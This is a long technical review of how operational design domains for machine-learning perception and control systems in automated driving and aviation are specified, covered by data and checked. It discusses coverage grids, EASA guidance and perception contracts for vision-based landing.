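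Automatic labelling is another option. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four vision-language models, which interpret images together with text, on 232 ODD concepts that included light, moderate and heavy precipitation. The best model recognised 73% of the concepts overall, and the best on weather recognised 77%. For each concept, the researchers chose ten images that showed it clearly, so ordinary driving footage would probably be harder. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Ünal and colleagues consider this accuracy useful for offline audits but too low for an on-board sensor.

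False alarms matter as much as misses here, and the test on 232 concepts did not measure them. If 500 of 10,000 frames show light rain, a model that finds 77% of them and wrongly labels 3% of the other frames as light rain produces 385 correct labels and 285 wrong ones. About 43% of the frames in the "light rain" set would then be mislabeled.

Such errors can hide a weakness, as Herd and colleagues found when they moved clear-day results into the foggy category. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier that had to recognise people in celebrity photographs (*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, 2025). The classifier failed on 69% of women wearing hats, but automatic labels made the failure rate appear to be only 38%, because they put 7,393 images in a group that really had 2,947.

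Their correction uses the share of labels that are right, which people estimate by checking 60 images per attribute. In the rain example, 57% of the "light rain" labels are right, as are 98.8% of the "no light rain" labels. If the detector misses 10% of objects in the first set and 2% in the second, then

true miss rate in light rain = (0.10 × 0.988 − 0.02 × 0.43) / (0.57 + 0.988 − 1) ≈ 16%

For the women in hats, the correction gave 61%, much closer to the truth. The correction assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on whether the label is right, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. The assumption looks doubtful in rain, because the labelling model will tend to miss the faintest drizzle, where the detector probably does best.

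Annotators also make mistakes when labeling the objects themselves. One participant in the 2023 study suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on a rainy night than by day. Another, in the companion paper, worried more about hundreds of annotators interpreting the same instructions differently than about boxes being two pixels off.

Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a team that splits its recordings into training and test sets frame by frame will test the network on scenes it was trained on. Cappi and colleagues warn against putting consecutive frames from one video into different sets. Splitting by day avoids this, but if the 50 hours of light rain came from eight wet days, only two might be left for testing. The result would then depend heavily on those two days and the streets the car used.

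A new camera or an ageing lens can alter the images after the training set is built. The phrase in the written domain stays true, as with the change of viewpoint in the first section, so the team may see no reason to reopen its coverage table. Cappi and colleagues ask teams to collect data with equipment as close as possible to what the system will use in operation, estimate the effect of any differences, and validate the system on the actual equipment.

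### Conditions and pixels

Sensor changes are a clear example of a more general mismatch between the human terms of an ODD and the numbers a network receives. A two-megapixel colour image contains about six million numbers, and an enormous variety of images would fit "light rain, daytime, urban road".

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a paper from the supplier Bosch, distinguish the ODD distribution from the sensor-data distribution. The first describes how often different conditions, roads and objects occur. The second describes how often different sensor readings occur, and it depends on the first:

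P(image) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(image | condition)

A written ODD usually specifies only which conditions are allowed. It doesn't specify how often they occur, P(condition), or the distribution of images they produce, P(image | condition), which depends on the camera, the processing software and every visual detail that the condition leaves open. The training data can therefore become less representative while the vehicle stays inside its ODD, for example when a wetter winter changes P(condition) or a new camera changes P(image | condition).

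More detail in the ODD would help only up to a point. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can list every property that matters to a network, and that specification becomes impossible at the level of pixels. They recommend recording in varied real conditions, so that unspecified details such as clothing, paint and puddles vary by chance. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the surrounding system to pass on only inputs that are both inside the ODD and in-distribution. A later section covers out-of-distribution detection, which addresses the second requirement.

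### Recovering the network's own domain

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the safety conference SAFECOMP, Ryan and McDermid (2024) go further, arguing that a network's operating domain is fundamentally different from the human description and that engineers who rely too heavily on the description when testing will gain false confidence and miss safety problems. A human operator understands the environment much as the designers do and can notice when a machine has left it, but a network lacks that understanding. In their example, a detector mistakes street art on a building for a bus, an error that no reasonable list of weather and road types would have led a tester to look for.

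They also doubt the usual remedies. They think a stricter ODD, more edge cases and more training data will "plug a few more holes", at a cost possibly out of proportion to the benefit. They would still use the human description to design the network, but would then examine the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers would analyse the gaps for hazards and look first for a remedy elsewhere in the system, retraining only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it.

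Ryan and McDermid don't test this proposal in the paper, and they say they are unsure how feasible it is. Engineers would have to translate the network's internal representation into something a safety analyst can use. Monitoring would have to distinguish a harmless lapse in one frame from a dangerous one. Each round of retraining could also change the network's domain and force the team to repeat part of the safety analysis.

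The claim about cost is the weakest part of the argument, because the paper doesn't compare the two approaches. The paper's other main example, the 2018 fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, also supports the argument only partly. The automated car kept reclassifying a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and lost information about the pedestrian's trajectory as it did so. The changing classifications fit the argument about the network's domain, but engineers could have made the software keep the trajectory without knowing anything about that domain.

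The warning about false confidence is more convincing, because a team can fill every cell of its coverage table and still know little about how the network responds to details the table omits.

### Why teams keep human-readable attributes

Human-readable attributes have practical advantages over a description of the network's internal state. A reviewer who has never seen the network can ask why the dataset contains no light rain on urban roads. A test engineer can trace a failure to a requirement and to the images that were supposed to cover it. Ünal and colleagues note that many markets, including Germany, require automated vehicles to comply with their ODD. California's DMV couldn't have barred Waymo from a region of pixel space the way it could from freeways, because nobody knows before a trip where images from that region will occur.

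Developers can also use readable attributes to decide what data to collect. Gannamaneni and colleagues compared their method with three that group a model's errors by features inside a neural network. One of these put 64% of all the classifier's misses into a single group with a generic description, which gives a data team little guidance on what to collect. Unlike a search along predefined attributes, though, these methods can find weaknesses that nobody had listed.

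The two approaches overlap. Ryan and McDermid also want a refined description that safety analysts can use, so engineers have to put whatever they learn from the network into terms people can understand. A sensible team would start with the ODD attributes, search the remaining errors for patterns that no attribute explains, and add attributes for the patterns it can describe. The set of attributes would still be incomplete, but its gaps would no longer depend only on what the ODD's original writers thought of.

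### Specifying a dataset from the ODD

*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) proposes a dataset specification that maps the ODD to an exhaustive list of attributes. The team then samples along each attribute and includes corner cases and variation within object classes. If Abrecht and colleagues are right, no such list can be exhaustive, but a team can still use it to find gaps in its data, such as having no recordings of light rain in a city by day.

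Cappi and colleagues ask for training and test data that engineers can trace to the ODD, with every operating situation sufficiently represented. But a test set used to estimate operational performance should contain conditions in the proportions expected in service. A single test set rarely does both well. Realistic proportions produce an average like the one that hid the fog results in the first section, while equal numbers for each condition give rare ones too much weight. The team can keep enough examples of every condition and weight the results by expected frequency when it needs an overall figure.

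The guideline also includes a formula for the size of the test set. If a test finds no errors in n independent samples, the true error rate p satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ (2/n) × ln(1/δ)

Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 0.5% therefore takes about 1,200 samples, twice the 600 from the exact calculation in the first section. The formula is more conservative, but it also covers tests in which some errors occur. It applies to "light rain, daytime, urban road" only if the samples come from that condition.

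Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026) proposed making the tracing systematic by modelling an ODD as a set of scenarios and assigning recorded data to each. An engineer could then check whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution is unbiased. The team would collect what is missing and prune what the ODD doesn't need. Pruning saves computation, but it could also remove some of the accidental variety that Abrecht and colleagues want to keep. Rabe has yet to evaluate the method on public driving datasets.

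*Towards Safer Cities* used maps to make part of such a comparison. It found four roundabouts in nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, and ten in the German dataset TruckScenes. There are 33 that trucks can use within 10 km of central Darmstadt, so a team can plan a route to record them. Temporary changes to the road, such as closed freeway lanes like those Waymo's vehicles entered, are much harder to cover. No comparable database lists them and existing datasets rarely label them, so teams have to record them when they happen to encounter them.

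Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction and derive the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded point, such as a combination of altitude and speed, has an affinity of 1 at its own location that falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the affinities α₁, α₂ and so on into

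α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

A new condition with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two recorded points, and almost none to the rest, scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. It belongs to the ODD if the threshold is 0.7 or lower.

This keeps the specified domain close to the data but doesn't guarantee that the data support a performance claim. The method merges repeated recordings of the same condition, so a condition recorded once counts as much as one recorded a thousand times. It also uses only the parameters that someone chose to record, so the resulting ODD cannot exclude water on the lens if that is not one of them.

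## Aviation: showing that data cover the specified domain

Waymo's published ODD lists operating conditions but doesn't describe data, while European aviation guidance asks for both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the EU, and its current guidance on machine learning is a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper gives applicants, usually manufacturers, early notice of what EASA expects before approving a system.

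The applicant must define an ODD for the AI/ML constituent, which consists of the machine-learning model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this ODD must capture the conditions in which the constituent has to work as expected and provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing the data.

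EASA also anticipates a specific means of compliance for testing, DM-08. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA expects the test data to cover the entire ODD and to be sufficiently complete and representative. Data are complete if they include every part of the ODD, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in operation. For example, data from a million routine flights may be representative but incomplete if the ODD includes take-offs from icy runways and the data contain none.

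DM-08 nearly states the first section's coverage condition, that the specified domain lies within the covered conditions. But it doesn't specify how much data is enough, and Stefani and colleagues find that engineers have no standard method for showing coverage.

### The status of the guidance

EASA presents its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, so Stefani and colleagues overstate its legal force when they write that EASA's guidelines mandate complete coverage. However, EASA can refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses for an individual certification project, so a manufacturer may have to deal with these objectives before they become rules.

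In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The 2024 issue covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). The draft adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Coverage matters more at Level 3 because no pilot is present to notice that the aircraft has met conditions its data did not include.

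EASA paid for research on the missing method through its MLEAP project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU money. The project's first task was data completeness and representativeness. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended domain are, how they selected their datasets, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

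### A separate domain for each layer

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how an aviation ODD can connect to data. Its four authors come from Thales, Airbus, NASA's Ames Research Center and a consultancy, and their approach feeds into a joint standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are drafting.

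They use "operational domain" to mean the conditions that the whole aircraft must handle. Engineers allocate all or part of that domain to each layer of the design, from the subsystem through the constituent to the model, and each allocation is an ODD. The model's ODD can be smaller than that of the constituent around it. The model must then not receive inputs that fall inside the constituent's ODD but outside its own, and the constituent has to handle those inputs another way, for example with conventional software.

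To describe an ODD, engineers list its parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often different values occur. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups:

- environmental parameters, such as temperature, wind and rain, and for cameras also brightness, contrast and blur
- operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch angle
- system health parameters, which state whether the system must still work with worn parts, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface

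A blur parameter could capture drops on the lens, which the phrase "light rain" in the previous section left out. Recording how often values occur also gives the distribution of conditions, which Abrecht and colleagues found missing from most written ODDs.

Their example is a flight envelope, the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. Speed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound. A constituent that helps during take-off has an ODD from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The lower altitude limit is negative because some airports lie below sea level. The team has too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train a model on them, so it limits the model's ODD to 0 ft and above. At an airport 1,000 ft below sea level, the aircraft is inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's, so the constituent must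 switch to another function.

The team has noticed a coverage gap and shrunk the model's domain to fit the data, but what the constituent must provide to the rest of the aircraft stays the same. Waymo may divide its domain internally in a similar way, but its published ODD describes only the whole vehicle.

Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data a model may meet in operation into categories, each with its own effects and remedies.

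| Category | Meaning | Take-off example | Possible effect and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | The model may still do poorly in some regions; detect these and switch to another function |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Malfunction; monitor extreme values |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, within intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | As for edge cases |
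| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Malfunction if it reaches the model; filter it out, then review whether the ODD should include it |
| Inlier | Faulty data that appear to be inside the ODD | 20,000 ft scaled wrongly to 2,000 ft | Wrong response; cross-check against a different kind of input |
| Novelty | Data inside the written ODD that a missing parameter should have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Wrong response; identify parameters better during design and limit the outputs |

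A point's category depends on the layer. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent. Some corners, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, are infeasible at every layer because no runway is that high.

An outlier may also mean that the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. A recording at Mach 0.45 is a true outlier if the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, but if they forgot them, the limit has to rise to perhaps Mach 0.5. The recording looks the same in both cases, so someone has to check the intended use to decide.

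Novelty is the most troublesome category for a planner. In the example, the ODD has only altitude and Mach number as parameters. Warmer air lowers the Mach number at a given airspeed, so the model receives an input within the normal range and returns a response meant for different conditions. A monitor that checks altitude and Mach number against their limits would not detect the problem. The example seems to exaggerate the effect, since 30°C of warming lowers the Mach number by only about 5%, but the mechanism is real.

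Kaakai and colleagues argue that monitoring may be unable to detect novelty, because a team that could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. This argument is convincing for a model with two numerical inputs but less so for images, where a detector may flag a picture as unusual even though nobody has named the unusual feature.

Engineers can use these categories to identify what kind of data they have, but not to determine whether they have enough. Kaakai and colleagues left verifying coverage to a later paper and noted that no aviation standard yet contained a process for it.

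### Counting combinations for a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose such a process. It has five steps.

1. Group related parameters. Precipitation type and intensity might become a single parameter, provided that this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from statistics.
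3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical. If a combination is merely rare, removing it requires the certification authority's consent.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where the parameter matters more for safety.
5. Check every remaining combination of bins, or cell, against the data.

A cell counts as covered if it contains at least one data point. Coverage is then

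covered cells / required cells

and it must equal 1. Otherwise the method produces a list of empty cells, from which engineers create new test scenarios before they check again.

This is stricter than the earlier checks that Stefani and colleagues review. Some researchers draw the smallest convex shape around all the data, but that shape can include large regions with no data. In a 2023 report, EASA and Collins Aerospace divided an ODD into subspaces, but they used only two categorical attributes and judged the result by eye.

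The case study is VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. It does the job of a planner, not a perception system. Its domain is much easier to divide because its inputs are five numbers rather than images.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
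| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduce two dimensions to one bin each: the last advisory, because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter, and the intruder's vertical speed, because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

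Two constraints then shrink the grid further. The first removes aircraft too far apart in altitude to come into conflict in the time left. A near mid-air collision requires a vertical gap of less than 100 ft, and the aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 ft/min, or about 53 ft per second. With τ seconds to closest approach, the largest relevant gap is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

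At ten seconds this is about 633 ft, and from about 26 seconds onward it includes the whole altitude range. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. The two constraints together leave 76,416 cells, 60.2% fewer than before.

Stefani and colleagues checked this grid against 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). Of the 76,416 cells that remained after the constraints, the rows covered 2,001 (2.62%). The researchers expected low figures because they hadn't designed those simulations for coverage.

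The size of a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage. If the 1.97 million rows had fallen at random across the 192,000 cells, only about seven cells would have been empty. Instead, the rows were concentrated in far fewer cells, averaging about 305 per covered cell, presumably because successive moments of one simulated encounter fall close together. The constraints then removed about 69% of the covered cells.

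#### What the reduction leaves out

Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative and say it keeps every safety-relevant combination. The claim holds for the altitude constraint, because no climb or descent within the permitted range could close the gap in time, but it doesn't hold for the constraint on aircraft that are moving apart.

Suppose an aircraft is 600 ft below a level intruder and descending at 500 ft/min, with 30 seconds to closest approach. The second constraint removes this state. But if the network wrongly advises a climb and the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft will be about 640 ft below the intruder when it starts to climb. If it climbs at 1,500 ft/min for the remaining 25 seconds, it gains 625 ft and passes within about 20 ft of the intruder's altitude. (This ignores the time needed to change from descent to climb.) The state is harmless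 only if the network gives sensible advice, and the test should establish whether it does.

Most of the 60% reduction comes from excluding diverging encounters. The altitude constraint removes about a fifth of the 192,000 cells, and this exclusion removes half of the rest. Restoring the diverging encounters would double the grid to about 153,000 cells, which a simulator could easily handle.

The two simplifications made before the constraints were applied remove far more. The ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, but a dataset could fill all 76,416 cells using only level intruders. The dataset could also leave out different previous advisories. VerticalCAS uses these to avoid switching back and forth, so the same geometry can call for different advice. DM-08 requires coverage of the whole ODD, so complete coverage of the reduced grid would not be enough. Stefani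 and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and deliberately kept it small, but an applicant would have to justify each of these simplifications.

### The same arithmetic for a camera

Perception systems usually have more attributes. Take an ODD with ten attributes and five values for each, such as five levels of rain and five of daylight. The number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

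A million images can cover at most 10.2% of them, even if no two images share a combination.

A team could instead require every pair of values, such as heavy rain with low sun. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each image contains 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. But such a set may still lack some of the 15,000 combinations of three values, such as a truck in fog at night or light rain on an urban road by day.

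So far, one image per combination is enough, and Stefani and colleagues stress that this shows only that someone tested there, not that the model behaved correctly. A performance claim needs many more. The calculation behind the 600 objects in the first section also applies to a single cell. For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the team needs n independent samples without a failure, where

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

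which gives n ≈ 3,000. For all 9,765,625 cells, that would be about 29 billion samples. The 76,416 cells of VerticalCAS would need about 229 million, which is feasible in simulation but not with recorded flights.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer images. If the values are evenly mixed, 75,000 images contain each pair about 3,000 times. However, the result for one pair is an average over the 390,625 cells that share it, so it can hide a bad cell just as the overall average hid fog in the first section. Any practical test of a camera therefore relies on similar cells behaving alike. The team can check whether they do by sampling some cells heavily and comparing them with their neighbours.

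Researchers in the car industry also measure coverage by scenario, meaning a short episode such as another car cutting in. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder et al., 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage. Type I concerns whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of an ODD. It is measured with tags taken from the ODD, such as "rain" or "night", and is complete when every category of scenario has at least one example with each tag. With twenty tags and ten categories, for instance, 200 combinations of tag and category need an example, but no example has to have both rain and night.

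Type II concerns whether the scenario catalogue covers the recorded data. De Gelder and colleagues measure this by time, by actors (the other road users), and by actors over time. They suggest using these metrics to argue that the set of categories is complete, since a catalogue with a missing category can still score 100% on the tags.

Suppose the recordings include a road worker waving traffic into another lane, but no scenario in the catalogue involves such a worker. The tag-based metric cannot reveal this omission. An actor-based metric can, because the worker appears in the data but in none of the scenarios. A time-based metric may miss it if the catalogue classifies the whole stretch as ordinary lane-following.

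Stefani and colleagues check only whether the data fill the specified grid. Kaakai and colleagues cover part of the reverse check, whether the ODD includes the conditions found in the data, by asking engineers to review outliers and update the ODD. An aviation applicant would benefit from doing both checks, but neither can find conditions missing from both the ODD and the recordings.

### Inside and outside a full grid

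Even when every cell in the grid is filled, inputs still vary within each cell. A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 ft of altitude, 200 ft/min of vertical speed and one second. The network's advice might change from "climb" to "descend" within the cell, and a single test could fall where the advice is correct. Formal verification, which proves a property for every point in a region, can cover the whole cell for a small network with five inputs, but Stefani and colleagues note that it is often difficult for deep networks.

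Images within a single camera cell can vary far more, as with "light rain, daytime, urban road" in the previous section. The network may also treat two images from one cell very differently, or fail to distinguish images from different cells. Stefani and colleagues therefore regard coverage of the network's internal representation as a separate task.

The grid also contains only the attributes that someone listed, so coverage can fall when a team identifies another one. If engineers add air temperature in ten bins to a fully covered grid, the same data may cover as little as 10% of the new grid. An applicant can also raise its coverage by merging bins or leaving out a parameter. The regulator and the applicant should therefore agree on the grid before anyone calculates coverage.

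For perception, the grid should also reflect what the planner needs. Stefani and colleagues would use finer bins where a parameter is more critical, but in their case study they relied on expert judgement and made the bins for each parameter equal in size. Suppose the estimated position of a runway is off by ten metres. At a distance of 3 km, the aircraft has time to correct its path, but at 300 m it may not. The grid therefore needs smaller bins and more samples close to the runway, even if the images there are easier for the network. The distance at which there is too little time left depends on how quickly the controller can correct an error, so an engineer can't determine it from the images or the written ODD.

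## Vision-based landing: deriving the domain from what the controller needs

A camera-based landing system could serve airports that lack radio landing aids. Engineers usually start defining its ODD from the approach they want the aircraft to fly. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of data and benchmarks for such systems, gives a typical example. The aircraft must be between 6,000 m and 280 m from the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline, and on a descent path of 1.8° to 5.2°. The sideways limit therefore shrinks from about 314 m to 15 m during the approach. These figures limit where the aircraft may be, but not how far perception may misjudge its position.

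Writing an ODD doesn't ensure that the training data matches it either. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that only 7,868 (64%) of the 12,212 synthetic training images for a landing system were inside that system's ODD.

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign first works out how much error the controller can tolerate, then looks for the conditions in which perception stays within that limit. The group derives the specified domain from these adequate conditions, which reverses the usual order.

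### The contract in a one-dimensional lane

A vehicle that steers by camera runs in a closed loop. At each step, the camera image depends on the vehicle's true state, such as its position, and on the environment, such as light or fog. A network turns the image into an estimate of the state, the controller computes a command from the estimate, and the command produces the next state.

The method needs a safe set of states and a controller that would keep the vehicle in that set if every estimate were correct. A perception contract then specifies, for each state in the set, which estimates perception may return. It has to meet two conditions:

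- **Correctness.** From every state in the safe set, any estimate that the contract allows leads to a next state that is also in the set.
- **Conformance.** In every environment of the domain, the real network returns only estimates that the contract allows.

Engineers can prove correctness with established methods from control theory because the proof involves no images. Conformance depends on the network, and the derived domain is the set of environments in which the network satisfies the contract.

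Suppose the state is a vehicle's offset x from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. The controller corrects half of the estimated offset z at each step:

next offset = x − 0.5z

The safe set runs from −1 to 1, so the contract allows every estimate with

2x − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 2

The estimate must lie between −2 and 2 m at the centre (x = 0) and between 0 and 4 m at the right edge (x = 1). An error of −1.2 m at the right edge gives an estimate of −0.2 m, so the controller steers right when it should steer left, and the next offset is 1.1 m, outside the lane. The same error at the centre would only move the vehicle to 0.6 m. An environment that causes this error at the right edge is outside the derived domain even if the written ODD permits it.

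A single error limit for the whole lane would have to be 1 m, which is too strict at the centre. Suppose drizzle causes errors of up to 1.5 m at the centre, falling steadily to 0.5 m at the edges, while low sun causes an error of −1.2 m within 10 cm of the right edge and none elsewhere. The derived domain includes drizzle but excludes low sun, even though low sun has a much smaller average error.

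The derived domain also depends on the road. If the lane had 1.2 m of room on each side, an error of −1.2 m at the edge would make the estimate zero, and the vehicle would stay where it was, just inside the lane. The domain would then include low sun, even though the network had not changed.

### Learning a contract from images

Real contracts involve several dimensions, and in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) doubt that people could write them by hand. They run the network on simulated images with known true states and check whether each estimate would keep the vehicle safe. A learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that separates the acceptable pairs of true and estimated states from the others. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the safety requirement. If it finds one, the algorithm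 adds that pair to the forbidden examples and builds a new tree.

They tested this on two simulated vehicles. One was an electric car that followed a 4 m wide lane at up to 3 m/s, with 24,144 training pairs from three kinds of road during the day and at dawn. The other was a farm robot that drove between rows of crops 0.76 m apart, with 7,733 pairs.

For the car, they divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions. They first required the car to move closer to the lane centre, and into better alignment with it, at every step. In 18 regions, at least one training image led to an estimate that broke this rule. Some of those regions were close to the centre, where a tiny error can put the car on the wrong side of the line. Astorga and colleagues then waived the rule for cars that were already nearly centred and aligned, where extra accuracy in perception didn't matter. This alone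 reduced the number of unsafe regions to 10.

With the relaxed rule and a speed that could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the algorithm found a contract for all 40 regions. In the 10 unsafe regions, the network returned some estimates that the contract excludes, so it doesn't conform there. A safety engineer thus learns at which positions and headings the perception is inadequate, including positions far from the centre where the car faces away from the centre.

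One contract covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. Let a be the error in estimated position in metres and b the error in estimated heading in radians. Positive errors steer the car further left. If a + b is below 0.163, the contract requires only that b be below 0.132. It sets no lower limit, because negative errors make the car steer back to the centre more sharply. The same asymmetry appears at the edge of the one-dimensional lane.

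The farm robot shows why a contract needs the true state as well as the error. Contracts that used only the errors worked in 4 of its 11 unsafe regions, while contracts that also used the robot's position and heading worked in all 11.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the car's contracts on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. With the relaxed rule, the contracts correctly classified 99.9% of estimates as safe or unsafe in the safe regions, but only 80% to 89% in the unsafe regions, where perception is weakest. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, from the same group, had earlier used simpler shapes for the allowed errors in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. Their method took about 5 seconds per region instead of more than 90, but in unsafe regions it accepted on average only half of the harmless training estimates.

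### Automated landing in changing light

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to derive a range of environments for a simulated landing system. In this system, a neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft follows a 3° slope from 2.3 km out at 10 m/s. It must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or break off the landing.

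The environment has two parameters, the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun relative to the runway. The algorithm starts with a wide range for each.

1. It samples aircraft states and lighting conditions and runs the network on the resulting images. For each state, it fits a typical estimate and a radius around it large enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
2. It computes every position the aircraft could reach if each estimate fell anywhere within that radius.
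3. If all these positions are inside the boxes, it stops and returns the contract and the range of lighting.
4. If some are outside, it splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, and repeats the process.
5. If at some moment all the reachable positions are outside the box, it returns the case as a counterexample.

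The researchers wanted at least 90% of estimates to satisfy the contract. To be 99.9% confident of measuring that share to within one percentage point, they needed

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the algorithm returned a domain in which 92.4% of the sampled estimates satisfied the contract.

The domain has an irregular shape. The algorithm removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15 on the simulator's scale. It also removed a region of nearly normal light, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its reference points. At the same sun angles, the network worked reliably in dimmer light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. A written rule such as "ambient light of at least 0.6" would include the conditions with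 glare and exclude the dim ones where the network works.

Li, Yang and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in conditions chosen at random from the derived domain, and all stayed inside the boxes. Of 10 landings in the lighting conditions that the algorithm had removed, 8 left the boxes. The removed conditions are clearly worse, though 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% inside the domain. The two successes outside it suggest that the algorithm removes some conditions in which the aircraft could land. A derived domain that is too small rules out flights unnecessarily, but that is a better mistake than deriving one that is too large.

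The derived domain depends on the aircraft's starting position as well as the light. The analysis assumed a starting height of 118 to 122 m. When the researchers widened that range to 100 to 140 m, the algorithm found a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it failed. The domain is therefore valid only for aircraft that join the approach within a narrow range of heights, a restriction that a list of acceptable weather would omit.

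They repeated the exercise with a small racing drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light. The perception was more erratic, so they required only 70% conformance. All 20 simulated flights inside the derived domain succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

### What stability adds

The contracts discussed so far only require the vehicle to stay within a safe set, so an aircraft could satisfy one while weaving from one side of the set to the other. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also requires the aircraft to settle close to its intended path.

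The approach uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target. If the controller keeps reducing this value until it is below a threshold, the system must end up near the target. A Lyapunov perception contract allows only estimates with which the value keeps falling.

In the lane example, the distance from the centre can serve as the Lyapunov function. A vehicle to the right of the centre will be closer to it at the next step if the estimate z lies between 0 and 4x. The table compares the errors (z − x) that each requirement tolerates.

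| True offset x | Error that keeps the vehicle in the lane | Error that brings it closer to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −1 to 3 m | −1 to 3 m |
| 0.5 m | −1.5 to 2.5 m | −0.5 to 1.5 m |
| 0.2 m | −1.8 to 2.2 m | −0.2 to 0.6 m |

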